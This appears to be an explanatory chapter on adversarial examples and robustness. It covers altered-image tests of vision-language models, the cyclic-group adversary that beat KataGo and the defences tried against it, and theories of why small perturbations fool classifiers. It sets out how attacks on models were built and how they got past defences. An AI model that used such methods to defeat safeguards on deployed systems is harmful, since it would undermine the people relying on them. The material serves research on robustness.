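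Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered the objects in pictures and tested five models that answer written questions about images, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used an image generator to add a leg to each of 91 animals, giving birds three legs and mammals five, and people removed unclear pictures. The models had answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly, but when asked how many legs the altered animals had, they were right 2.12% of the time. Across seven kinds of test, which also included logos with an extra stripe and chessboards with a missing piece, they averaged 17.05% accuracy.

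In ordinary pictures, counting a dog's legs and recalling that dogs have four legs give the same answer, so the visible number of legs and the kind of animal are confounded features. Vo and colleagues found that about 76% of all answers matched the correct answer for the familiar version, which suggests that the models rely on recall. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when they removed the background from the pictures, and fell by 2 to 6 points when they added the subject's name, such as "Adidas" above a shoe with four stripes.

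Recalled facts don't explain every mistake. Vo and colleagues also drew new grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. For that cell, the models often gave the number that would have fit the pattern. They could not have memorised this answer, so part of the problem is that they tend to continue whatever pattern is in the picture.

All five models date from the first half of 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores illustrate a type of failure, not how well current models perform. When Vo and colleagues retested some of the questions with more written reasoning before the answer, accuracy rose to about 40%, then fell as the reasoning grew longer.

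### How a weak player beat KataGo

Vo and colleagues knew what kind of mistake they were looking for, but researchers who attacked a Go program found a weakness they had not suspected. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

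KataGo plays Go far better than any person. It learned entirely from games against itself, as *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it explores. After the games, training adjusts the network so that its suggestions are closer to the moves the exploration favoured and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then plays the next games.

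KataGo trains on positions from games against a copy of itself. These games hardly ever contained cyclic groups, in which one player's stones form a closed loop around some of the opponent's. Such groups are legal but very uncommon in normal play. Self-play resembles adversarial training in that each side tries to beat the other, and training removes weaknesses that are easy to exploit. But a copy of KataGo misjudges the same positions as its opponent, so it may have no reason to steer the game towards them.

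In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network about any position but had no access to its parameters. A beginner would lose every game against a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

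Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass when ending the game meant losing it. They added a hand-written rule to KataGo to block this, then trained a second adversary against it, which won by using cyclic groups. The second adversary beat the KataGo network it had trained against in all 1,048 games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Against KataGo without the hand-written rule, it won 97% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting much stronger than the best human players, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

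The adversary plays Go poorly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and over 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about the level of a beginner. In a typical game it makes poor moves from the start and builds a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group, forming a loop, and the adversary slowly surrounds the loop. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole loop. A person with a few months' experience might see the danger in time to save the stones.

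David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network adds up the empty points next to a group by passing information from stone to stone. Around a loop, it may count the same points repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the loop matters. When they broke it by changing a single stone, the network's evaluation changed dramatically, though the state of the game was almost the same. Even after a billion visits of search, KataGo still chose a losing move in five positions from lost games.

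People could copy the strategy because it relies on building a loop of stones rather than on an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would almost certainly be enough for a human professional to beat anyone. Other people have used cyclic groups against several other top Go programs. By contrast, a person could not reproduce the pixel changes of projected gradient descent by hand.

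KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with cyclic groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within months, the original adversary lost all 400 games against KataGo playing with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by using cyclic groups.

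Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

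| Program under attack | New adversary's method | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic group | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic group | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic group, continuing the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
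| After nine rounds | Cyclic group, separate training | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Cyclic group | 65,536 | 78% |

Every program in the table plays close to or well above the level of the best humans. Except for the transformer, which had received little training, each took at least about four times as much computing power to train as the adversary that beat it.

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. After Wu added examples of this attack and of the latest cyclic one to KataGo's training, the gift adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that beat the May 2024 version with a larger, more elongated loop. Pelrine copied this attack by hand and beat the December 2023 version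 on the third attempt.

The nine rounds gave more protection, but not enough. The program they produced beat all the earlier adversaries, but the separately trained adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, falling to 4% at 4,096. The adversary that continued the rounds still won 42% at 65,536. In this experiment, about 18 times as much computing power went into the adversaries as into the defending program, so each new round took a lot of computation even though KataGo quickly learned to beat any one adversary.

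The transformer's result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and habits may discourage a program from exploring unfamiliar positions. *ResTNet* (2024), concurrent work by T.-L. Wu and colleagues, combined the two kinds of network. The combination beat a convolutional network of similar size in ordinary play and handled a set of cyclic positions better, but it still misjudged some of them. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger KataGo networks released in May 2024.

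The program that went through nine rounds became somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues rated it 107 Elo points below the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, which means it would lose about 65% of games against the original. It was still far stronger than any human. During the nine rounds, 18% of games were against an adversary. In preliminary tests, larger shares of adversarial data often caused big drops in ordinary strength. But Tseng and colleagues had also simplified other parts of KataGo's training, so the adversarial games may not have caused the whole decline.

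KataGo's own training used a much smaller share of cyclic positions. Its May 2024 version was slightly stronger than its December 2023 version, but it had also received months of further ordinary training, so the improvement doesn't show that the cyclic positions helped. The rules of Go don't force a choice between playing ordinary positions well and playing cyclic positions well, because a perfect player would do both. Any loss of strength has to come from limits of the network or the training.

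### When a failure points to missing data

A failure found by search proves that the model made an error, as long as people agree on the right answer. To show that missing data caused the error, researchers need to add similar cases to the training data, retrain the model and test it on others that they kept out of training. If the dog company added photographs of dogs without the artefact, the classifier would have to recognise other dogs without it, because it might get the added photographs right only by memorising them.

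In one such test, Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on the original ImageNet photographs together with pictures of their 30 objects in poses that had caused errors. On new poses of the same objects, its error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The added pictures taught the network to recognise a particular bus from almost any angle, but did little to help it recognise other buses.

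That result doesn't show whether more data would have helped, because the training pictures included only one three-dimensional object for each class. Hundreds of different buses in many poses might have taught the network what buses have in common. Alcorn and colleagues think this might work, but they expect more from models that make better use of three-dimensional information. Vo and colleagues did not retrain their models, so their experiment suggests a cause for the errors but doesn't test whether training on pictures of five-legged dogs would remove them.

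In Go, training on the added positions taught KataGo to defend against the cyclic attacks in those positions, but not against cyclic attacks in general. People find the later versions of the attack no harder to defend against than the original, and someone who has learned to beat one version can almost certainly beat them all. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even after training on many examples in which that feature decides the game.

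The examples may still have been too few or too similar. Wang and colleagues needed more computing power for each percentage point of win rate against the defended KataGo than against the original, and they think that much more adversarial training might make finding attacks require too much computing power. Tseng and colleagues also think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Cyclic groups were scarce in KataGo's original games, but adding some has not yet removed the weakness, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to their scarcity.

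## Whether small perturbations exploit missing data or real patterns in it

Upside-down buses and cyclic groups of stones were scarce in the training data, which helps explain the failures. Errors from bounded perturbations are harder to explain this way. A classifier can label a photograph of a dog as an ostrich after a faint change to its pixels, even though the image still shows the same dog in the same pose and the training set may contain hundreds of similar dogs. Researchers disagree about whether such errors mean that the data is missing something.

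### Rare pockets of input space

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported these errors in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong answer of their choice, and succeeded with every image and network they tried. They suggested that adversarial images lie in low-probability "pockets", which random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. Their results with handwritten digits fit this idea. Changes averaging about 6% of the brightness range made a small network misclassify every digit in its training set, while random noise averaging 10% caused no errors.

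A pocket would be an extreme missing case. If a network's pockets had a combined probability of 1 in $10^{20}$, no practical training or test set would contain an example, and the pockets would add almost nothing to the missing mass. They could still lie close to every photograph. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that should tell positive numbers from negative ones. It is right about irrational numbers and wrong about rational ones (fractions of whole numbers). A number picked at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so a random test would find no mistakes, but every number has mistakes arbitrarily close to it.

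Tanay and Griffin point out that this leaves open why training would produce such a strange rule. Another difficulty is that adversarial inputs often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one network also fools others. Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two separate training sets, and many of the inputs that fooled a network trained on one set also fooled networks trained on the other. If the pockets were accidents of a particular sample, they should have been in different places in networks trained on different samples.

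In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples transfer between models because networks behave too much like linear classifiers. Thousands of tiny changes, each matching the sign of its pixel's weight, can add up to a large change in the weighted total. Tanay and Griffin replied that the unaltered image's total also grows with the number of pixels. When they enlarged pictures of digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible as before.

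One explanation starts from the fact that photographs occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible images. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes within that slice, but the data hardly constrain the angle at which the boundary crosses it. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers. The first is 1 for dogs and −1 for everything else, and the second always stays between −0.01 and 0.01. One classifier answers "dog" when the first number is positive. Another adds 50 times the second number to the first and answers "dog" when the total is positive. This total is between 0.5 and 1.5 for dogs in the data and between −1.5 and −0.5 for everything else, so both classifiers are always right on the data. An attacker has to change the first number by at least 1 to fool the first classifier, but can always fool the second by changing the second number by just over 0.03.

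More data from the same source would not reveal the second classifier's flaw, because the second number would never vary enough. This gap is like the one in the dog company's photographs, in a direction that people would not think to check. Developers can close it without new data by penalising large weights. Tanay and Griffin found that a suitable penalty prevented the strongest adversarial inputs for linear classifiers.

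### Predictive features that people cannot see

In the example, the second number carries no information about the answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that small perturbations often change something that does. For a task with two classes, they write the correct answer $y$ as +1 or −1 and treat a feature $f$ as a function that gives each input a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

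$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho,$$

which means that its sign tends to match the answer. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if this still holds after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

Here $\inf$ is the lowest value the adversary can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but the adversary can make the feature's average agreement with the answer negative.

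An invented example shows how a feature can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose that being a dog shifts each of 2,500 pixels by 0.01 of the brightness range, up or down in a fixed pattern, and that not being a dog shifts them the opposite way. Each pixel also varies independently for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A single pixel gives the right answer only about 51.6% of the time. But a classifier can add up all the pixels, flipping the sign of those that the dog pattern shifts down. The total then averages 25 for dogs and −25 for other pictures, with a standard deviation of 12.5, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An adversary who can change every pixel by 8/255 can move the total by about 78. This lowers the average for dogs from 25 to −53 and makes the sign almost always wrong. In the scaled form of the definitions, the feature's usefulness drops from about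 0.89 to −1.9.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the training photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule that turns each class into another, such as every dog into a frog.
3. Use projected gradient descent to alter the photograph slightly until the classifier gives the target class.
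4. Replace the photograph's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network only on these altered and relabelled photographs, and test it on unaltered test photographs with their normal labels.

To a person, the pictures in the new training set look mislabelled. Networks trained on them still classified 63.3% of the normal test photographs correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when they were fixed. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original photographs got 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

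The design with fixed targets gives the more convincing result. Every training picture labelled "frog" shows a dog, so a network that learned to recognise the visible animal would label test dogs as frogs and score close to zero. To score well, it must learn patterns from the perturbations that also appear in ordinary photographs of frogs.

With random targets, some of the accuracy could come from a side effect of the attack. Altering a picture towards "frog" may also make it slightly more frog-like in ways that people could see if the change were larger. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier only on provably robust features. When trained on the random-target set, the classifier correctly labelled 23.5% of the normal test photographs, so these features explain part of the result. When trained on the fixed-target set, it scored only 6.81%, worse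 than guessing. A more complex classifier might find more of these robust features, but in the fixed-target set they are associated with the wrong label.

Non-robust features also explain why adversarial inputs transfer between networks, since networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data can learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-target set, and some did better than others on the normal test. When the same kinds of network were given ordinary training instead, those that had done better were more easily fooled by adversarial inputs made for the original classifier.

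They also made a training set with fewer non-robust features by rebuilding each photograph so that it contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the rebuilt photographs produced a network with some robustness, so the vulnerability depends partly on which features the training images contain. On this view, the training data contain real information that people cannot see, and the network uses it.

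### Errors of a single network

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that other adversarial inputs don't use such information. He trained a target network on CIFAR-10 and ten more networks of the same design, each from different random starting weights. He then searched for changes that would make the target network give a chosen wrong answer while the other ten kept the right one. With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, the search fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network gave the same wrong answer for 0.8% of the altered pictures, compared with 52.1% for pictures altered by the ordinary attack.

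He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on the non-transferable pictures labelled 2.5% of the normal test photographs correctly. It gave 75.9% of them the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, so it had learned to recognise the visible objects and attach the wrong names to them. It had learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs from the perturbations.

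With the ordinary attack, Nakkiran's network got 23.7% right and gave the shifted label for 40.4%, so it relied on the visible object more often than on the faint patterns. When he limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. How much the network relies on each therefore depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also constructed a task in which, he argues, the data have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand large changes to every pixel. But when he trained a network on 10,000 pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change about a hundredth of that size flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust after one pass through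 the data and became fragile later, as it fitted the wrong labels. Memorising some wrong labels may be worthwhile on Feldman's long-tailed data, but here it leaves errors close to almost every picture.

Ilyas and colleagues accept these results. They reply that they never claimed all adversarial inputs use real features, and that removing a network's individual errors would still leave non-robust features for an attacker to use. Networks learn nothing from the non-transferable pictures, which Ilyas and colleagues see as further evidence that transfer and non-robust features are linked.

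Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that how common each kind is depends on the size of the perturbation. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured how far the average output of these four moved when an attack altered a picture, and divided this by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the correct and wrong classes. A score near 1 means the four networks respond as if the picture belonged to the wrong class, while a score near 0 means their output hardly changes, so the error is specific to the attacked network. The table gives the results for a network that was trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and got 94.1% of unaltered test photographs right.

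| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At 1/255, most attacks fail, but most of those that succeed exploit errors specific to one network. The drop in accuracy implies that these errors affect roughly 18 of every 100 test photographs at 1/255 and roughly 36 at 3/255, where they account for a smaller share of successful attacks but far more attacks succeed. At 8/255 their share is only 0.2%, yet Nakkiran found such errors for nearly every picture by searching for them. An ordinary attack instead follows the steepest slope of the loss, and when large enough changes are allowed, that slope usually leads to features that many networks have in common.

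Crawford and colleagues confirmed the link with learning in their own relabelling experiments. Training on pictures from the ordinary attack gave 62.0% accuracy on the normal test with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets. Training on non-transferable pictures gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. They also found that slight cropping, rotation or recolouring undid most of the non-transferable errors. After these changes, the attacked network went back to the right answer about 86% of the time, compared with pictures from the ordinary attack, which still got the same wrong answer about 95% of the time.

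Changing the training method removed many of the network-specific errors without any new data. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters that still give a low loss when they are changed slightly. It cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack to 79.1%. But the change needed to alter the features that networks share stayed at about 0.013 of the brightness range, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. The same photographs were enough to avoid many of the network-specific errors, which is evidence against missing data as their main cause.

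Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of adversarial input lie on a continuous spectrum, so any threshold such as 0.10 is partly arbitrary. The score is also limited because all five networks learn from the same training photographs. If the dog company trained five networks on its pictures, all five could learn the artefact rule, and removing the artefact from a dog picture would then change all their answers. The score would be close to 1, although the artefact has nothing to do with dogs. A high score shows that networks reliably learn a pattern from a particular training set, but the pattern may not predict anything elsewhere.

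### Errors close to every point

High-dimensional geometry can also make errors both rare and close to most inputs, without any strange pockets. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using a task whose data distribution is known exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on.

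"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. After training on 50 million distinct points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A search that moved only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Because the search never left the sphere, the adversarial points are valid inputs with a definite right answer, and each is as likely as any other point on its sphere.

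Gilmer and colleagues proved that such closeness is unavoidable for any classifier that makes even a few errors on this task. If it gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance $d$ to the nearest error is at most about

$$d\ \approx\ \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of at most about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to 1 in 10 million raises the limit only to about 0.23.

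This is because each coordinate of a random point on this sphere has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045. Errors are as far as possible from the other points when they all lie in a cap at one end of the sphere. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface includes every point whose coordinate in that direction exceeds about 0.10, and most points have a coordinate close to 0, so most points are near the cap. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues tested came close to this limit.

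These errors are missing cases in that the training sample didn't include them, and for one type of network, more data removed them. This network's boundary is always an ellipsoid, so it can represent the right answer exactly. When every training point was new, it learned a perfect boundary. When it reused the same million points, 325 of the 500 numbers that set the ellipsoid's shape ended up outside the correct range, though its estimated error rate was about 1 in $10^{20}$. Starting from a perfect boundary didn't prevent this. Further training lowered the average loss but pushed the boundary into the spheres, because average loss gives little weight to such rare errors. The experiment shows that enormous amounts of data may not be enough for a given network, but it doesn't rule out that they could be.

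The theorem applies to points spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are arranged very differently. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real classes of images occupy a fraction of image space that shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. This breaks the assumptions of the main theorems on the inevitability of adversarial inputs, so robust classifiers may be possible. In practice, attacks still became easier at higher resolution. For an adversarially trained network that classified photographs of seeds, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of pictures fell more than fivefold as resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The paper leaves open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

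Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the geometry of what a network accepts instead of the geometry of the data. They consider all images to which a network assigns a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, they start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels to raise the network's confidence until it passes 90%. They then measure how widely the resulting images spread, using the participation ratio

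$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the $j$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If all the variance is in one direction, the ratio is 1. If three directions have variances 4, 1 and 1, it is $6^2/18=2$.

An image in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network, the region of images it confidently assigned to a class had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 3,060, while photographs of that class had a ratio of about 10. A second measure, which estimates dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network's region and about 20 for photographs. The paper's main comparison, 3,060 with 20, takes one number from each measure, but the gap is very large on both. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this extensive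 passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move a picture of a dog into the region for "cat".

Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional confident regions. The most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, and for a few of their classes, the search turned noise into recognisable images of dogs or horses. For ordinary networks, the resulting images still looked like noise. CLIP, a model trained on a massive collection of captioned images, had similarly extensive confident regions, even for a caption of random letters, so a large training set had evidently not solved the problem.

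The search starts from random noise, which already varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a small adjustment is enough, the final images keep almost all the spread of that noise. A ratio of 3,060 may therefore mainly show that the region lies close to most noise images, so it isn't independent evidence of why the region is close. The ratio also measures overall spread and ignores gaps, so a scatter of isolated points can have a high ratio even though each point has no extent. The nearest-neighbour method uses local structure, but an accurate estimate would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, which is why Salvatore and colleagues report its estimate as a lower bound.

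The comparison with photographs is also uneven. People still see a dog in a photograph after someone adds faint noise to any of its pixels, so the images that people accept as dogs also extend in all 3,072 directions. The figures of 10 and 20 describe the photographs in a dataset, a much narrower set. A real difference remains, though, because the networks confidently classify pure noise as a cat and people would not. The link between dimension and robustness is a correlation among existing networks, and Salvatore and colleagues treat lower dimension as a likely requirement for robustness, not a proven way to achieve it.

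### Missing from which distribution?

If a gap means examples that the same collection process would have supplied in a larger sample, the relabelling experiments are the clearest evidence against one. The faint patterns predicted the labels of test photographs from the same process, so a larger sample would contain the same patterns and give a network more evidence for them. The ellipsoid network is the clearest evidence for a gap, because it failed with a million points from a distribution and succeeded with an unlimited supply from the same one. Nakkiran's black and white pictures fall between the two, because their fragility comes from fitting the wrong labels in a particular sample, which has more to do with errors in the data than with omissions.

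If training data is judged against the inputs a model receives in use, whether perturbed photographs count as missing data depends partly on whether anyone attacks the model. Without an attacker, carefully perturbed photographs almost never occur, so leaving them out of the training set barely lowers average accuracy. But the non-robust patterns could still fail without an attack if they arise from how somebody collected and processed CIFAR-10. The relabelling experiments cannot distinguish such patterns from ones that frogs have everywhere, since both would predict the labels in its test set. Testing the relabelled networks on photographs from another source would help to separate them. A collapse in accuracy would suggest that the patterns came from how the dataset was made, like the dog company's compression artefact, rather than from the things photographed, like fur.

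The claim that the training data omit something is most convincing when the data are compared with the distribution people intend the model to handle. People want a dog to be labelled a dog even if the image contains a faint pattern typical of frogs. Ordinary photographs seldom combine the two, so the visible animal and the pattern almost always indicate the same label, and the data lack the cases that would separate them. A training set can therefore contain more predictive features than people notice and still lack examples whose labels people would find obvious. Collections of labelled photographs also hardly ever include images of noise, which people would refuse to call a cat.

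This reasoning assumes that the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged, which becomes doubtful for larger changes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on adversarial inputs, describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo attacked adversarially trained image classifiers. The changes were less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, yet they also altered the judgements of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. If people no longer see the original animal in the altered picture, then the picture isn't an example of that animal that was missing from the training data.

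## How much more data robustness needs

The network that had to tell two spheres apart became perfectly robust once it had an unlimited supply of training points. If image classifiers are vulnerable for the same reason, larger training sets should make them robust too. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found an early sign that sample size matters. They used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 until a network classified nearly all its training photographs correctly even under attack. On test photographs, it was right about 87% of the time without an attack but only 47% with one, so it had learned to resist attacks mainly on the photographs it had trained on.

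### The Gaussian model

To find out how many examples robustness needs, Schmidt and colleagues studied an artificial task that is simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers. A fixed pattern $\theta^*$, which the learner doesn't know, also has $d$ numbers, with a typical size of 1. The correct answer $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is the pattern multiplied by $y$ plus random noise:

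$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),\qquad \|\theta^*\|=\sqrt{d}.$$

The noise $\sigma$ is much larger than the pattern, at a fixed multiple of $d^{1/4}$. An attacker can change each number by at most $\epsilon$. Schmidt and colleagues proved three results, in which $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants:

- If the multiple is small enough, a single example is very likely to give a classifier with a standard error of at most 1%.
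- For $\epsilon$ up to 1/4, the average of $n \ge c_1\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples is very likely to give a robust error of at most 1%, except that one example is enough when $\epsilon$ is tiny.
- With $n \le c_2\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 1/2, no better than always giving the same answer.

For a fixed $\epsilon$, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the dimension. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and the square root of that is about 55. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 150,528 numbers, with a square root of about 388, so photographs of that size would need about seven times as many examples. The actual number also depends on $\epsilon$ and the constants.

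A worked example shows where the extra requirement comes from. Suppose $d$ is 3,072, every number in the pattern is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each example by its answer, averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. Its approximate accuracy is:

| Examples averaged | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
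|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 49% | 1% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 99% | 54% |
| 15 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99% |

When the weights are learned from one example, each is mostly noise. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, because the errors in the 3,072 weights largely cancel out. An attacker can stop them cancelling by changing each input number in whichever direction makes the classification worse, so a wrong weight is as useful to the attacker as a right one. Averaging more examples shrinks the errors and leaves the attacker less to exploit.

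Other learning methods can't avoid the problem, because the attacker can work from the training set alone. The attacker uses the examples to make a best guess of the pattern, then subtracts this guess from new inputs with the answer +1 and adds it to those with the answer −1. The two groups then look identical to anyone who has seen only the same examples. The attack works if every number in the guess is smaller than $\epsilon$. This holds when there are few examples, because a sensible guess from such noisy data stays close to zero.

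In this model, adversarial failures come entirely from having too few examples to estimate a faint pattern accurately, since anyone who knew the pattern could build a robust classifier. The training data is not missing any recognisable kind of input.

The requirement also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task in which every number in the input is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for good standard accuracy, and also for robust accuracy if the classifier first rounds each number to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1. Without rounding, linear classifiers still need many examples for robust accuracy. Adding a similar step to networks greatly reduced the data they needed for robustness on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference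 on CIFAR-10. Building knowledge about the data into a classifier can therefore reduce the number of examples it needs, if that knowledge suits the task.

Real photographs may also be less noisy than the model assumes, so the theorem doesn't establish how many a network needs. But Schmidt and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they trained networks on subsets of image datasets. Reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of standard accuracy. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

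### Where adversarial training protects a network

If adversarial training mainly protects a network near its training examples, attacks should succeed more often on inputs far from those examples. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this on adversarially trained networks in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. They measured each test image's distance from the training set by comparing the network's internal representation of it with those of the five most similar training images. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on 37.9% of the test photographs that the network normally classified correctly, and the success rate rose with distance from the training set. This is only a correlation, and unusual photographs may be harder to classify for other reasons.

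Zhang and colleagues also looked for "blind spots", valid inputs that a network classifies correctly but that its training has not protected from attack. They found them on MNIST by slightly lowering the contrast of the digits, which turned the black background dark grey. The network still classified about 98% of the digits correctly. But when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, the attack's success rate rose from 9.7% on the original digits to 75% at nine-tenths of the contrast and 99% at seven-tenths. This is partly because the same change is larger relative to a fainter digit. When the limit was reduced in proportion to the contrast, the rates were 15% and 82%.

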